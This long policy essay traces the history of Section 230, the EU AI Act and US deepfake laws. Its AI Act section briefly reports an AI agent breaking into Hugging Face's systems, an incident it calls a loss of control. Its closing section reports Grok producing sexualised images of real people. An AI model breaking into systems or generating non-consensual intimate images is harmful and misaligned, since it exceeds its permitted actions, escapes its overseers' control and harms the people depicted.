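The scientists at Asilomar worked with the technology they were trying to control, but the US senators who voted for the first federal law on internet content in June 1995 knew far less about theirs. *Section 230*, by the former congressman Christopher Cox, cites a study from the same week that found 52 per cent of the senators had no internet connection.

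Congress passed the Communications Decency Act in February 1996 as part of a much larger telecommunications law. Its sponsors wanted to keep online pornography away from children, but the Supreme Court struck down the main bans the following year. Section 230, which congressmen Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote, was part of the same Act and survived. It protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and companies such as Facebook and YouTube later built their businesses on that protection.

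### The pornography scare of 1995

In 1995 people found sexual pictures online mainly on Usenet, a collection of thousands of public discussion groups on every kind of subject, and on adult bulletin boards, which were private computers that customers dialled by telephone. Most of these boards were separate from the internet, and they usually charged a fee and asked for proof of age.

James Exon, a Democratic senator from Nebraska, had a friend download some of the most extreme pornographic pictures online. He put printed copies in a blue folder and invited other senators to look at them during the live televised debate. Few senators wanted to cast a vote that someone might later call pro-pornography, according to a Time magazine article attached to Charles Grassley's Senate speech *Cyberporn* (1995). The Senate approved Exon's proposal by 84 votes to 16 on 14 June 1995. The Justice Department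 had not asked for a new law, because sending obscene material across state lines was already a crime.

Twelve days after the vote, Time put online pornography on its cover. The article reported a study that Martin Rimm had done as an engineering undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University. It gave two numbers that readers could easily confuse.

Rimm's survey covered 917,410 pictures, stories and film clips from adult bulletin boards. His team mostly analysed the operators' written descriptions instead of the files themselves.

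The second number, 83.5 per cent, came from Usenet. Rimm counted posts in 32 groups where people shared pictures, and classed 17 of the groups as pornographic. *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes*, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, quotes his finding that those 17 groups contained 4,206 picture posts, or 83.5 per cent of the total. The total must therefore have been only about 5,000 posts.

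Time gave the figure of 917,410 and immediately afterwards reported that 83.5 per cent of the pictures in these Usenet groups were pornographic. On the day the article appeared, Grassley told the Senate that 83.5 per cent of 900,000 images on the internet were pornographic.

Rimm's other figures gave a very different impression. Pornographic pictures made up about 3 per cent of Usenet messages, and Usenet carried 11.5 per cent of internet traffic. Rosenberg (1995), in *Talking Back to Time*, multiplied the two and got less than half of 1 per cent of internet traffic. Rimm argued that the right figure was 2.5 per cent, because pictures are much larger files than text, and Rosenberg found this persuasive. Rimm had also checked 11,576 World Wide Web sites and found sexual images on nine.

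Outside experts could not check Rimm's study before Time's article came out, because the magazine had agreed to keep it secret in return for an exclusive. Godwin (1995), in *JournoPorn*, adds that law students, not specialists in the subject, edited the journal that published it. Godwin, a lawyer for the EFF, compared Rimm's method to judging all printed matter by the adult bookshops in Times Square. Time's reporter told the Associated Press that he regretted not distinguishing bulletin boards from the internet more clearly. AP's *Internet Porn Survey Debated* (1995) reports that he had cut a sentence that did so because the article was too long. 21stC's *Cyberporn study* reports that Grassley dropped Rimm as a witness at a Senate hearing after an investigation into the research was announced.

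The EFF opposed Exon's bill, but its objection to the headline figure is correct, and anyone can confirm it from Rimm's own numbers. The Senate voted before the study appeared, so the study does not explain the vote. Exon's folder and the television cameras probably mattered more, and they fit Kuran and Sunstein's account of how vivid examples and fear for one's reputation can get a bill passed. Parents could still have reason to worry despite the study's errors, because even a small share of internet traffic could contain a great many pictures, and Time described a ten-year-old boy who had received some by email from a stranger.

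### What the Act banned

The Act made it a crime to knowingly send "obscene or indecent" messages to anyone under 18, or to display sexual material online in a "patently offensive" way where a minor could see it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which sued to stop the law, gives the maximum penalty as two years in jail and a $250,000 fine. Publishers had a defence if they took effective steps to keep minors out, such as asking for a credit card number.

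In American law, a work is obscene only if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The Constitution does not protect obscene material, but it protects adults' right to see much that is merely indecent. The Act did not define "indecent", and its ban on patently offensive material used only one part of the obscenity test. The Act made no exception for works of serious value, so a frank web page about preventing AIDS might have been illegal.

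In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that protecting children was a legitimate aim but held that the Act suppressed too much speech between adults. Most public forums on the internet were open to everyone, so a writer could rarely be sure that no child was reading. Commercial pornography sites could afford to check ages, but most people who published without charging could not. The Court thought filtering software would soon give parents a reasonably effective alternative. It also noted that Congress had held no hearings on the Act's particular problems.

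The government had defended the Act by citing earlier rulings on radio and television. The Court answered that the reasons for regulating broadcasters, such as the shortage of frequencies, did not apply to the internet. The Court left the ban on obscene messages in place, although the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Communications Decency Act and Section 230 (1996)* wrongly lists that ban among the parts the Court struck down.

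### How Section 230 got into the same law

Section 230 began as an answer to a different problem. In 1991 a New York court ruled that the online service CompuServe was not responsible for a defamatory post in one of its forums, because it did not review posts before they appeared. In May 1995 another New York court reached the opposite result in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. An anonymous user of Prodigy's message board had accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, of fraud. Prodigy removed posts it considered offensive, so the court treated it like a newspaper, which is responsible for everything it prints. The two rulings gave companies a reason not to moderate their boards, since removing some bad posts could make them liable for the rest.

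Cox and Wyden wrote a bill to reverse this, partly as an alternative to Exon's. House Speaker Newt Gingrich had also opposed Exon's proposal, calling it a violation of free speech, according to Time's *Online Erotica*. The House approved the Cox-Wyden measure 420 to 4 in August 1995. Congress then put both proposals into the final law, although Exon's threatened people with prison over online content and the Cox-Wyden measure relied on companies and parents to deal with it.

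Section 230 gives websites two protections. First, courts may not treat a website as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posts. If a customer writes a false and damaging review of a restaurant, the owner can sue the customer but not the review site. Second, a website is not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. The protections do not cover federal crimes or copyright, and a website remains responsible for anything it helps to create.

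Nobody had challenged Section 230 in *Reno*, so it stayed in force. Five months later, a federal appeals court read it very broadly in *Zeran v. America Online*. Someone had posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts that joked about the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, listing the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Strangers called him with abuse and threats, at one point about every two minutes. He complained to AOL, but more advertisements appeared.

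Zeran argued that Section 230 should not protect a company that knew about a harmful post. A bookshop, for example, can be liable for selling a defamatory book if it knows what the book contains. The court disagreed, reasoning that if every complaint created a risk of liability, companies would delete whatever anyone complained about. Other courts followed this decision, so most websites had no legal duty to remove a defamatory post even after a warning.

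In 2008, however, another appeals court refused to protect a flat-sharing site that required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, because the site had written the questions itself. But in 2016 a third court dismissed a case brought by three women against Backpage, a classified advertising site through which traffickers had sold them when they were minors. The women argued that Backpage had designed its rules to help traffickers avoid detection. Cox, who defends Section 230, cites the case as an example of the controversy over courts protecting companies that seem complicit in crimes.

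### Data, recommendations, minors and trafficking

Critics of the internet industry now complain about several harms that the 1996 Act did not address. Section 230 is much more relevant to some of these harms than to others.

The Act has little to do with data collection. A company that records what its users read and buy is responsible for its own conduct, so the limits on this collection come mainly from privacy law. In 1998 Congress passed a law on data about children under 13, but for decades it passed no general privacy law. Time's 1995 article had given some warning. It mentioned that bulletin boards were building databases of their customers' sexual tastes, and that computer records had embarrassed a couple of dozen Harvard students, but the Act's bans did not address such records.

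Recommendation systems, which choose the posts each user sees, usually by predicting what will hold their attention, are harder to classify. Section 230 clearly covers a video that a user uploads, but perhaps not the company's decision to recommend it. The Supreme Court took up this question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), a case about Islamic State videos on YouTube, but decided the case on other grounds. In 2024 an appeals court ruled that TikTok could be sued over the death of a ten-year-old girl who had tried a choking "challenge" after the app recommended a video of it. The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech. Other appeals courts have extended Section 230 to recommendations, so whether the law protects them still depends on where someone sues.

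Cases about harm to minors often depend on whether a post or the product itself caused the harm. A parent who blames a particular post will usually lose, but lawyers have had more success with claims about design, such as feeds that never end and notifications that arrive at night. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable to a young woman who said their apps had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health.

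Trafficking is the clearest example of Section 230 blocking victims' lawsuits, as the Backpage case showed, and the only one that has led Congress to make a major exception.

### The 2018 amendment

Section 230 has no revision procedure or expiry date, so Congress could only change it by passing another law. It did so in April 2018 with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA. The act made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. It also removed Section 230's protection from some state prosecutions, and from lawsuits by trafficking victims against websites that knowingly took part in the trafficking.

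The results were disappointing. Federal agents had shut down Backpage five days before the president signed the law, using older criminal laws that Section 230 had never blocked. By March 2021 prosecutors had brought only one case under the new offense. The classified ads site Craigslist closed its personal ads in the United States because of the legal risk, and much of the sex trade's advertising moved to websites based abroad, where American police found it harder to get evidence. Sex workers said they had lost safer ways to find and check clients. The law gave victims a better chance of suing, but courts have disagreed about how much a website must have known to be liable.

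### Arguments over keeping it

Cox argues that without Section 230, any service that shows users' posts, from restaurant review sites to support groups for crime victims, would face unlimited lawsuits. Small websites would suffer most, because even a lawsuit they win can cost more than they earn. Defenders also point out that the law lets companies remove abuse without becoming responsible for everything they miss, a risk that the *Stratton Oakmont* ruling showed was real.

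Critics reply that the right to sue the person who wrote a post is little use when nobody can find that person, as happened to Zeran. A company can then profit from a harmful post and ignore the victim's complaints. Some critics would protect only companies that actively look for illegal material.

The debate is harder to settle because politicians want opposite things. Cox recalls that Joe Biden called for the repeal of Section 230 after Facebook refused to take down a false advertisement about him, while Donald Trump's administration complained that companies removed too much. Repeal would not clearly satisfy either side, because companies would probably delete more posts to avoid lawsuits, and the Constitution would still protect many of their decisions about what to remove.

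The critics' strongest objection is to *Zeran*, because a duty to respond to complaints is workable. American copyright law has had one since 1998, and in 2025 Congress created another for intimate images posted without consent, including those made with AI. But people have used false copyright complaints to remove criticism, which is the abuse the *Zeran* court feared.

In December 2025, senators from both parties, led by Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin, introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 after two years. They hoped the deadline would force technology companies to negotiate a replacement.

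### The return of age checks

Congress tried again to protect children from online pornography in 1998, with a narrower law aimed at commercial websites. The Supreme Court kept that law on hold in 2004 because the government had not shown that filtering software would be less effective than the law. By the 2020s most American teenagers had smartphones, and many states decided that filters were not enough.

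A 2023 Texas law requires a commercial website to check that its visitors are adults if more than a third of its material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld it 6–3 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Clarence Thomas, who had joined the majority in *Reno*, wrote the opinion. He reasoned that the 1996 Act had effectively banned speech between adults, while the Texas law only required adults to prove their age. The Court therefore applied a less demanding test than it had in 1997. Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, argued that Texas should have had to show that no less restrictive measure would work as well.

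The senators in 1995 relied on poor evidence and wrote a bad law, but they may have been right that children's access to pornography would become a serious problem. Researchers still disagree about how much harm this access does, and a court ruling about free speech cannot settle that. The law only partly fits the pattern of rules written around the wrong failure mode, because it failed mainly for being too broad, and the harm it targeted grew after the courts struck it down.

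The Texas law also has a weakness, because its one-third rule uses the share of a site's content that is pornographic as a proxy for the risk to children, rather than the amount of pornography a child can find there. A large social network could carry millions of pornographic videos and still fall below the limit.

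## The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, spent almost three years consulting experts on artificial intelligence before it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its proposal dealt mainly with AI used to judge people, such as software that ranks job applicants or flags benefit claims as possible fraud. Nineteen months later the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could write essays, computer code and legal letters. ChatGPT did not fit the draft, and European legislators responded by adding a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which companies can build into many products.

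That chapter has applied since August 2025, but most of the original rules do not yet apply. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules on uses such as hiring and public benefits until December 2027, so the harms that prompted the law will be among the last it covers.

### The harms behind the proposal

The Commission wrote its proposal around predictive AI, software that uses past data to estimate things such as whether someone will repay a loan. Such software had already contributed to serious harm, most famously in the Netherlands.

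From about 2005 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused more than 20,000 parents of cheating on childcare benefits. For part of that time it used a risk-scoring program to choose which claims officials should examine, and the program raised the risk scores of applicants who were not Dutch citizens. Officials often demanded the whole benefit back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Many families fell deep into debt. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, three months before the Commission published its proposal.

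The software only partly caused the scandal, because Dutch officials and courts had also applied the benefit rules very harshly. The scandal also does not fully explain the proposal, since the Commission had set out its plans for an AI law in February 2020. But it was a clear example of the problem the Commission had in mind, because parents could not find out why the program had flagged them, which made the decision hard to challenge. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide, still uses hiring decisions and applications for public benefits to explain why Europe needs the law. Companies had run into similar trouble with hiring. Amazon, for example, had dropped an experimental recruiting program that marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

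### Four tiers of risk

The Commission sorted AI systems into tiers according to how people would use them.

| Tier | Examples from the 2021 proposal | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Governments scoring citizens on their behaviour | Ban, sometimes with exceptions |
| High risk | Ranking job applicants, marking exams, assessing credit | Checks before sale and monitoring afterwards |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that AI is involved |
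| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No new duties |

The proposal banned four practices: social scoring, harmful manipulation that people do not notice, exploiting the weaknesses of groups such as children, and most police use of live facial recognition in public places. Legislators later added four more, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

Most of the rules concerned the high-risk tier. A system could be high-risk because it was a safety component of a product that EU law already regulated, such as a lift or a medical device, or because its purpose was on a list covering eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The company that developed a high-risk system would have to check its training data for bias, test its accuracy, keep technical records and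 make sure a person could oversee it.

### One system, one purpose, one provider

The Commission borrowed much of this approach from product safety law. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) identifies the assumptions that came with it: that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each company involved has a distinct role. These assumptions hold for a lift. The manufacturer knows what it is for, an inspector can test it before anyone rides in it, and its function will be the same in ten years. The assumptions also suit a program that only ranks CVs.

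A system's tier depended largely on its intended purpose, the use that its developer, called the provider, described in the instructions and advertising. This purpose was a proxy for danger, and an official can look it up much more easily than measure what a program does to thousands of applicants.

This proxy does not work well for a general-purpose model, because the same model can translate a menu, correct an essay and rank job applicants. Its developer does not choose among these uses and so has no high-risk purpose to declare. If a small firm paid for access to such a model and built a recruiting tool with it, the firm would be the provider of a high-risk system under the 2021 draft. It would have to show that the training data were suitable, although it had never seen them. The developer would have no duties, even though it had the data and could fix the model.

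The drafters had some warning of this. OpenAI had in June 2020 offered selected users access to GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, and the Commission's definition of AI included systems that generate content. But few members of the public had used such a model, and nothing comparable to the Dutch scandal had happened with one.

### How general-purpose models came into the law

The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The Council's first response was to leave general-purpose AI out. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), which Slovenia drafted that November while it held the presidency, stated that a general-purpose system had no intended purpose, so selling or using one would trigger none of the law's requirements. According to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from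 scope* (2021), the law would still cover such a system if someone combined it with a high-risk application.

The exemption for general-purpose AI followed from the Commission's definitions, but a technology with no single purpose can end up in any of the high-risk uses, which is a good reason not to exempt it. The exemption was deliberate, since the drafters had discussed general-purpose AI and researchers at Stanford University had published a long report on its risks three months earlier. The same text explicitly excluded national security, which the EU treaties leave to member states.

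France reversed the decision when it took over the Council presidency. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) reports that the French text of May 2022 deleted the exemption. The text also gave some duties to providers of general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes, so that developers would share responsibility with the companies building on their work.

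The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT, according to the Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024). Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reports that the Commission was to adapt the duties for general-purpose systems later through implementing acts, which are detailed rules made under an existing law.

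France had begun the repair six months before ChatGPT's release, but ChatGPT is probably why it went further. Duties in the Council's version still depended on whether customers might put a system to a high-risk use. Parliament, which voted on 14 June 2023, wanted duties for developers of what it called foundation models, however customers used them. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for relying on companies' codes of conduct instead, partly to protect young European AI companies. The negotiators agreed on binding rules that December.

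According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. All providers of general-purpose models must give technical information to the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Providers of the most capable models, which the law identifies mainly by the amount of computation used in training, must also test for systemic risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

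These systemic risks are very different from an unfair benefits decision. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of control over AI.

### The 2026 postponement

The Act became law in August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The dates below include the changes of July 2026.

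| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those providers, and duties to disclose the use of AI |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
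| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

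The main reason was a lack of technical standards. The Act states its high-risk duties in general terms, such as an "appropriate level" of accuracy, and standards are supposed to turn these duties into requirements that a company can check. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards. According to the European Parliament, they missed an April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

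National governments were also late. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcement.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) objects that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment hardly changed this. In her view, Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, by contrast, calls the amended rules more proportionate and friendlier to innovation. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide, also notes in the amendment's favour that the EU withdrew nothing already in force and added new bans.

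Raposo is largely right about the high-risk rules. The amendment reduced paperwork for smaller companies and moved AI in industrial machinery to a separate law, but it left most of the duties and the list of uses unchanged. The delay was reasonable, because companies could not follow standards that did not exist.

However, people judged by these systems will wait longer for protection, in some cases well past the new dates. The rules will not apply to a private company's system already on the market when they begin, unless its design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring existing systems into line. A benefits office could therefore use a program like the Dutch one without following these rules until more than nine years after the Dutch government resigned, although data protection law would still apply.

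The wait matters because the harms that the 2021 proposal targeted were not minor. The Dutch scandal hurt tens of thousands of families, and governments and companies still use predictive AI to make decisions about people. General-purpose models have added to these dangers. The proposal was incomplete, which is a less serious fault than targeting the wrong harm. It is too early to say whether the dangers it missed will prove larger than those it covered.

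### Enforcement and the new ban

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. From the same day, companies had to tell people when they were talking to a chatbot and label deepfakes.

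Shortly before, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced and what they had changed in response.

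The AI Office may struggle to check what providers tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of Parliament point out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The office had 145 staff in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff.

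A ban that took effect on 2 December covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A provider breaks the rule by selling a system for that purpose, or by failing to take reasonable precautions when such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result of the system's design. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

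The part about foreseeable results is an important departure from the 2021 approach because it does not depend on the intended purpose. A company that sells a general image generator can be liable even if it never intended it to be used to undress people in images. The ban will still need active enforcement. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported the next day that nine of the ten most popular websites for making such images were still available in the EU. One day is too short to judge the ban, but many operators had not withdrawn on their own.

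### How the Act can change

Unlike Section 230, the AI Act came with several ways to update it. One is delegated power, which lets the Commission change parts of the law without new legislation. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list or remove them, and it can adjust the computing threshold for the most capable models. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and can extend this by another three. The power lasts five years from August 2024, but instead of expiring then, as it would under a sunset clause, it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

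The Commission can use its delegated power to add uses only within the eight areas already on the list. It could add a new kind of hiring software, for example, but it would need a new law to create a ninth area for companion chatbots or to ban a practice.

The Act also requires the Commission to consider every year whether the lists of bans and high-risk uses need changing. The Council suggested in 2021 that it do so every 24 months. By August 2028 the Commission has to report on whether to add new areas, and by August 2029 on the Act as a whole. It has to repeat both reports every four years. Legislators would still have to close any gaps the reviews identify.

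The Commission proposed amending the AI Act in November 2025, and the amendment came into force eight months later, whereas NIH took thirty months to revise its guidelines on recombinant DNA. The approaching deadline for high-risk systems put pressure on everyone to agree, so a gap in the law with no such deadline could stay open much longer.

Codes of practice are easier to change than the law. They are voluntary documents that describe in detail how companies can meet their duties. Gardhouse and colleagues find, for instance, that the Act contains little about criminals misusing AI agents, while the code for general-purpose models requires extensive precautions. The weakness of codes is that companies can decline to sign them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed that code, but X accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, according to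 Soares. X and Meta must still obey the Act, but they can propose their own ways of doing so. The 2026 amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve codes through an implementing act, on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect.

### Are AI agents the next gap?

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account, with little supervision. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office. Claude found suppliers for drinks the staff wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave a discount to almost anyone who pressed for one. It once offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The shop lost money over the month, though many of Claude's decisions would have looked harmless individually. Gardhouse and colleagues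 argue that the Act's measures of performance, such as accuracy and consistency, are poor at detecting this kind of failure.

Lawyers disagree about how well the Act covers agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that legislators defined AI by what it does so that they would not have to update the definition for every new design. Agents meet every part of that definition, including its reference to "varying levels of autonomy". *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the Act's reliance on a fixed intended purpose is a basic flaw, because an agent decides for itself how to reach a goal and may do things that nobody planned.

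*AI Agents Under EU Law* is right about the definition, but the definition does not settle which duties apply. Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones, and an agent for general office work usually has no high-risk purpose. Suppose a shopkeeper asks such an agent to fill a vacancy, and it ranks the applicants and rejects most of them. If the developer's terms forbid using the agent for hiring, the shopkeeper may become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all of a provider's duties. The developer would not have to hand over its technical documents, because it had ruled out that use. If the agent ranked the applicants without being asked to, it is unclear who changed the agent's purpose.

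The Act deals better with the most dangerous agents, because its chapter on general-purpose models covers the models that power them. The Hugging Face break-in involved a cyberattack and a loss of control, both systemic risks that providers must already assess. For incidents like that, the problem is mainly enforcement. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that occasional checks will be enough, since an agent can do damage between them.

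The gap is therefore widest for ordinary AI agents used in everyday business. In November 2026 the Advisory Forum, a body of outside experts that advises the Commission on the Act, discussed agents as a possible topic for future work. Legislators could adapt their approach to intimate images and make providers responsible for what an agent will foreseeably do, whatever its stated purpose. That would require another amendment, because the Commission's delegated powers do not cover such a change.

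## The first laws on deepfakes

The EU's December 2026 ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent came more than seven years after the first American laws on deepfakes. A deepfake is a picture, video or sound recording made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they never did. In 2019 Texas and California passed laws on deepfakes in elections, and Virginia and California passed laws on sexual ones. Public debate was mostly about elections and fraud, although nearly all the deepfake videos researchers found that year were pornographic.

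*The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) traces the word "deepfake" to a Reddit user who opened a forum in November 2017 for putting the faces of famous actresses into pornographic videos. Deepfake software learned from hundreds of photographs of two people. One part learned to reduce any face to a short description of its expression and angle, and two other parts each learned to draw one of the two people from such a description. When a user fed in a video of one person and had the software draw the other, the second person's face appeared with the first person's expressions. Reddit closed the forum after three months, but the code was already public and other programmers kept improving it.

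### Four laws in one year

Virginia acted first on deepfakes. In 2014 it had banned spreading explicit pictures of people without their consent, and Burke Connection's *Virginia General Assembly Expands Revenge Porn Law* reports that state legislator Marcus Simon proposed updating the ban to deal with deepfakes. The Virginia General Assembly's *HB2678* (2019) extended the ban to protect people whose pictures someone had used to make a recognisable fake.

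The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019) made it a crime to create a deepfake video and have it published shortly before an election. It passed the state House 141 to 3, and no senator voted against it.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 730* (2019) covers deepfakes in elections, and its *Assembly Bill No. 602* (2019) covers deepfakes in sexual material. Assembly member Marc Berman wrote both bills, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed them on the same day in October.

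| Law | When it applies | What the accuser must show | Consequence | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, elections | 30 days before an election | Intent to deceive, and to hurt a candidate or influence the result | Up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine | None |
| California, elections | 60 days before an election | Malice, and intent to hurt a candidate's reputation or deceive voters | Candidate can sue for damages or a court order | 1 January 2023 |
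| Virginia, sexual images | Always | Malice, and intent to coerce, harass or intimidate | Up to a year in jail and a $2,500 fine | None |
| California, sexual images | Always | The maker knew, or should have known, that the person had not consented | Victim can sue, for up to $150,000 in set damages if there was malice | None |

California's law on election deepfakes exempts anyone who marks the video with the words "This video has been manipulated", but a disclaimer is no defence under its law on sexual deepfakes. The difference makes sense because a label can stop a voter from being fooled but does little for a woman whose face appears in a pornographic film.

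The California Assembly Democrats (2019) presented the election law as a defence against campaigns to confuse voters. According to Government Technology's *California Considers Deepfake Ban for Election Integrity*, one example behind the lawmakers' fears was a video in which Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, seemed to slur her words. Someone had made it without AI by slowing down a recording, and by July 2019 it had more than 6 million views on Twitter.

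Berman's definition covers such a clip anyway, because it depends on whether a manipulated recording would mislead a reasonable person, whatever tool its maker used. This avoids the mistake in the Locomotive Acts, which defined vehicles by their source of power. But the law would not have applied to the Pelosi video, which appeared in May 2019, when no election was near.

The ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected to the election bill. The Mercury News (2019) reports that the EFF thought the bill's test was too vague because it depended on whether the original recording would have given people a "fundamentally different" impression of the candidate. The ACLU thought the exemptions for journalists were too narrow.

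Because the law had an expiry date (a sunset clause), legislators had to return to it. Three months before it would have lapsed, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 972* (2022) extended it to 1 January 2027.

### Counting deepfakes in 2019

Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold software for detecting deepfakes, published the first large count of deepfake videos in September 2019. Ajder and colleagues at the company found 14,678 online, up from 7,964 seven months earlier. Nine websites devoted to deepfake pornography held 13,254 of them, and ordinary pornography sites held another 802, together 96 per cent of the total. The videos on four of the nine sites had more than 134 million views. Every person the researchers identified in the pornographic videos was a woman, and 99 per cent worked in entertainment.

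The method probably exaggerated pornography's share. The researchers collected everything they could find on the specialist sites, but on YouTube they counted only channels that mainly published deepfakes, and elsewhere they searched for the word "deepfake", which someone trying to fool voters would leave out of the title. Ajder also told IEEE Spectrum for *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* that his team had largely skipped the dark web and sites outside the English-speaking world. Still, there were about 14,000 pornographic videos, so a few hundred missed political ones would have changed the percentage only slightly.

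DeepNude, an app that went on sale in June 2019, turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude in 30 seconds. It did not work on photographs of men. Its makers withdrew it within days, after press coverage brought in more customers than their servers could handle, but other people were soon distributing copies.

The researchers found that suspicion of deepfakes was already doing damage in politics. Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had been out of sight for months when his government released a New Year's address. He looked odd in it, and opponents called it a deepfake. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and cited his appearance in the video as proof that something was wrong. Analysts later found no sign of manipulation, and the government said Bongo had suffered a stroke. A ban on fake videos cannot prevent this kind of harm, because the video was apparently real.

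Ajder said at the time that people worried about politics and fraud were forgetting the women whom deepfake pornography was already harming (Tech Times, 2019). Virginia and California had laws that addressed this harm, but they were hard to use. Virginia's law required an intent to harass the victim, which a man who sold fake videos of an actress to strangers might not have had. California's law had no such requirement, but a victim first had to find out whom to sue, and most makers were anonymous.

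### The Take It Down Act and Grok

Congress passed the Take It Down Act almost unanimously, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. Its campaigners included teenagers whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of someone without consent, whether the image is real or fake, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Unlike Virginia's law, the Act doesn't require prosecutors to prove that the publisher of a fake image of an adult meant to cause harm. They can instead show that harm resulted.

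Since May 2026, websites that host users' posts have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid complaint, so a victim can get it taken down without knowing who made it. Civil liberties groups warn that people will use false complaints to remove lawful material.

Four months before that duty began, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would readily undress people in photographs. Users replied to a woman's photograph asking Grok to put her in a bikini, for example, and Grok posted the altered picture publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's pictures that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate did not separate altered photographs of real people from invented figures, so it overstates the number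 of victims. But even if only one image in ten showed a real person, Grok made twenty times as many of those images in 11 days as the total number of deepfake videos Deeptrace had found online.

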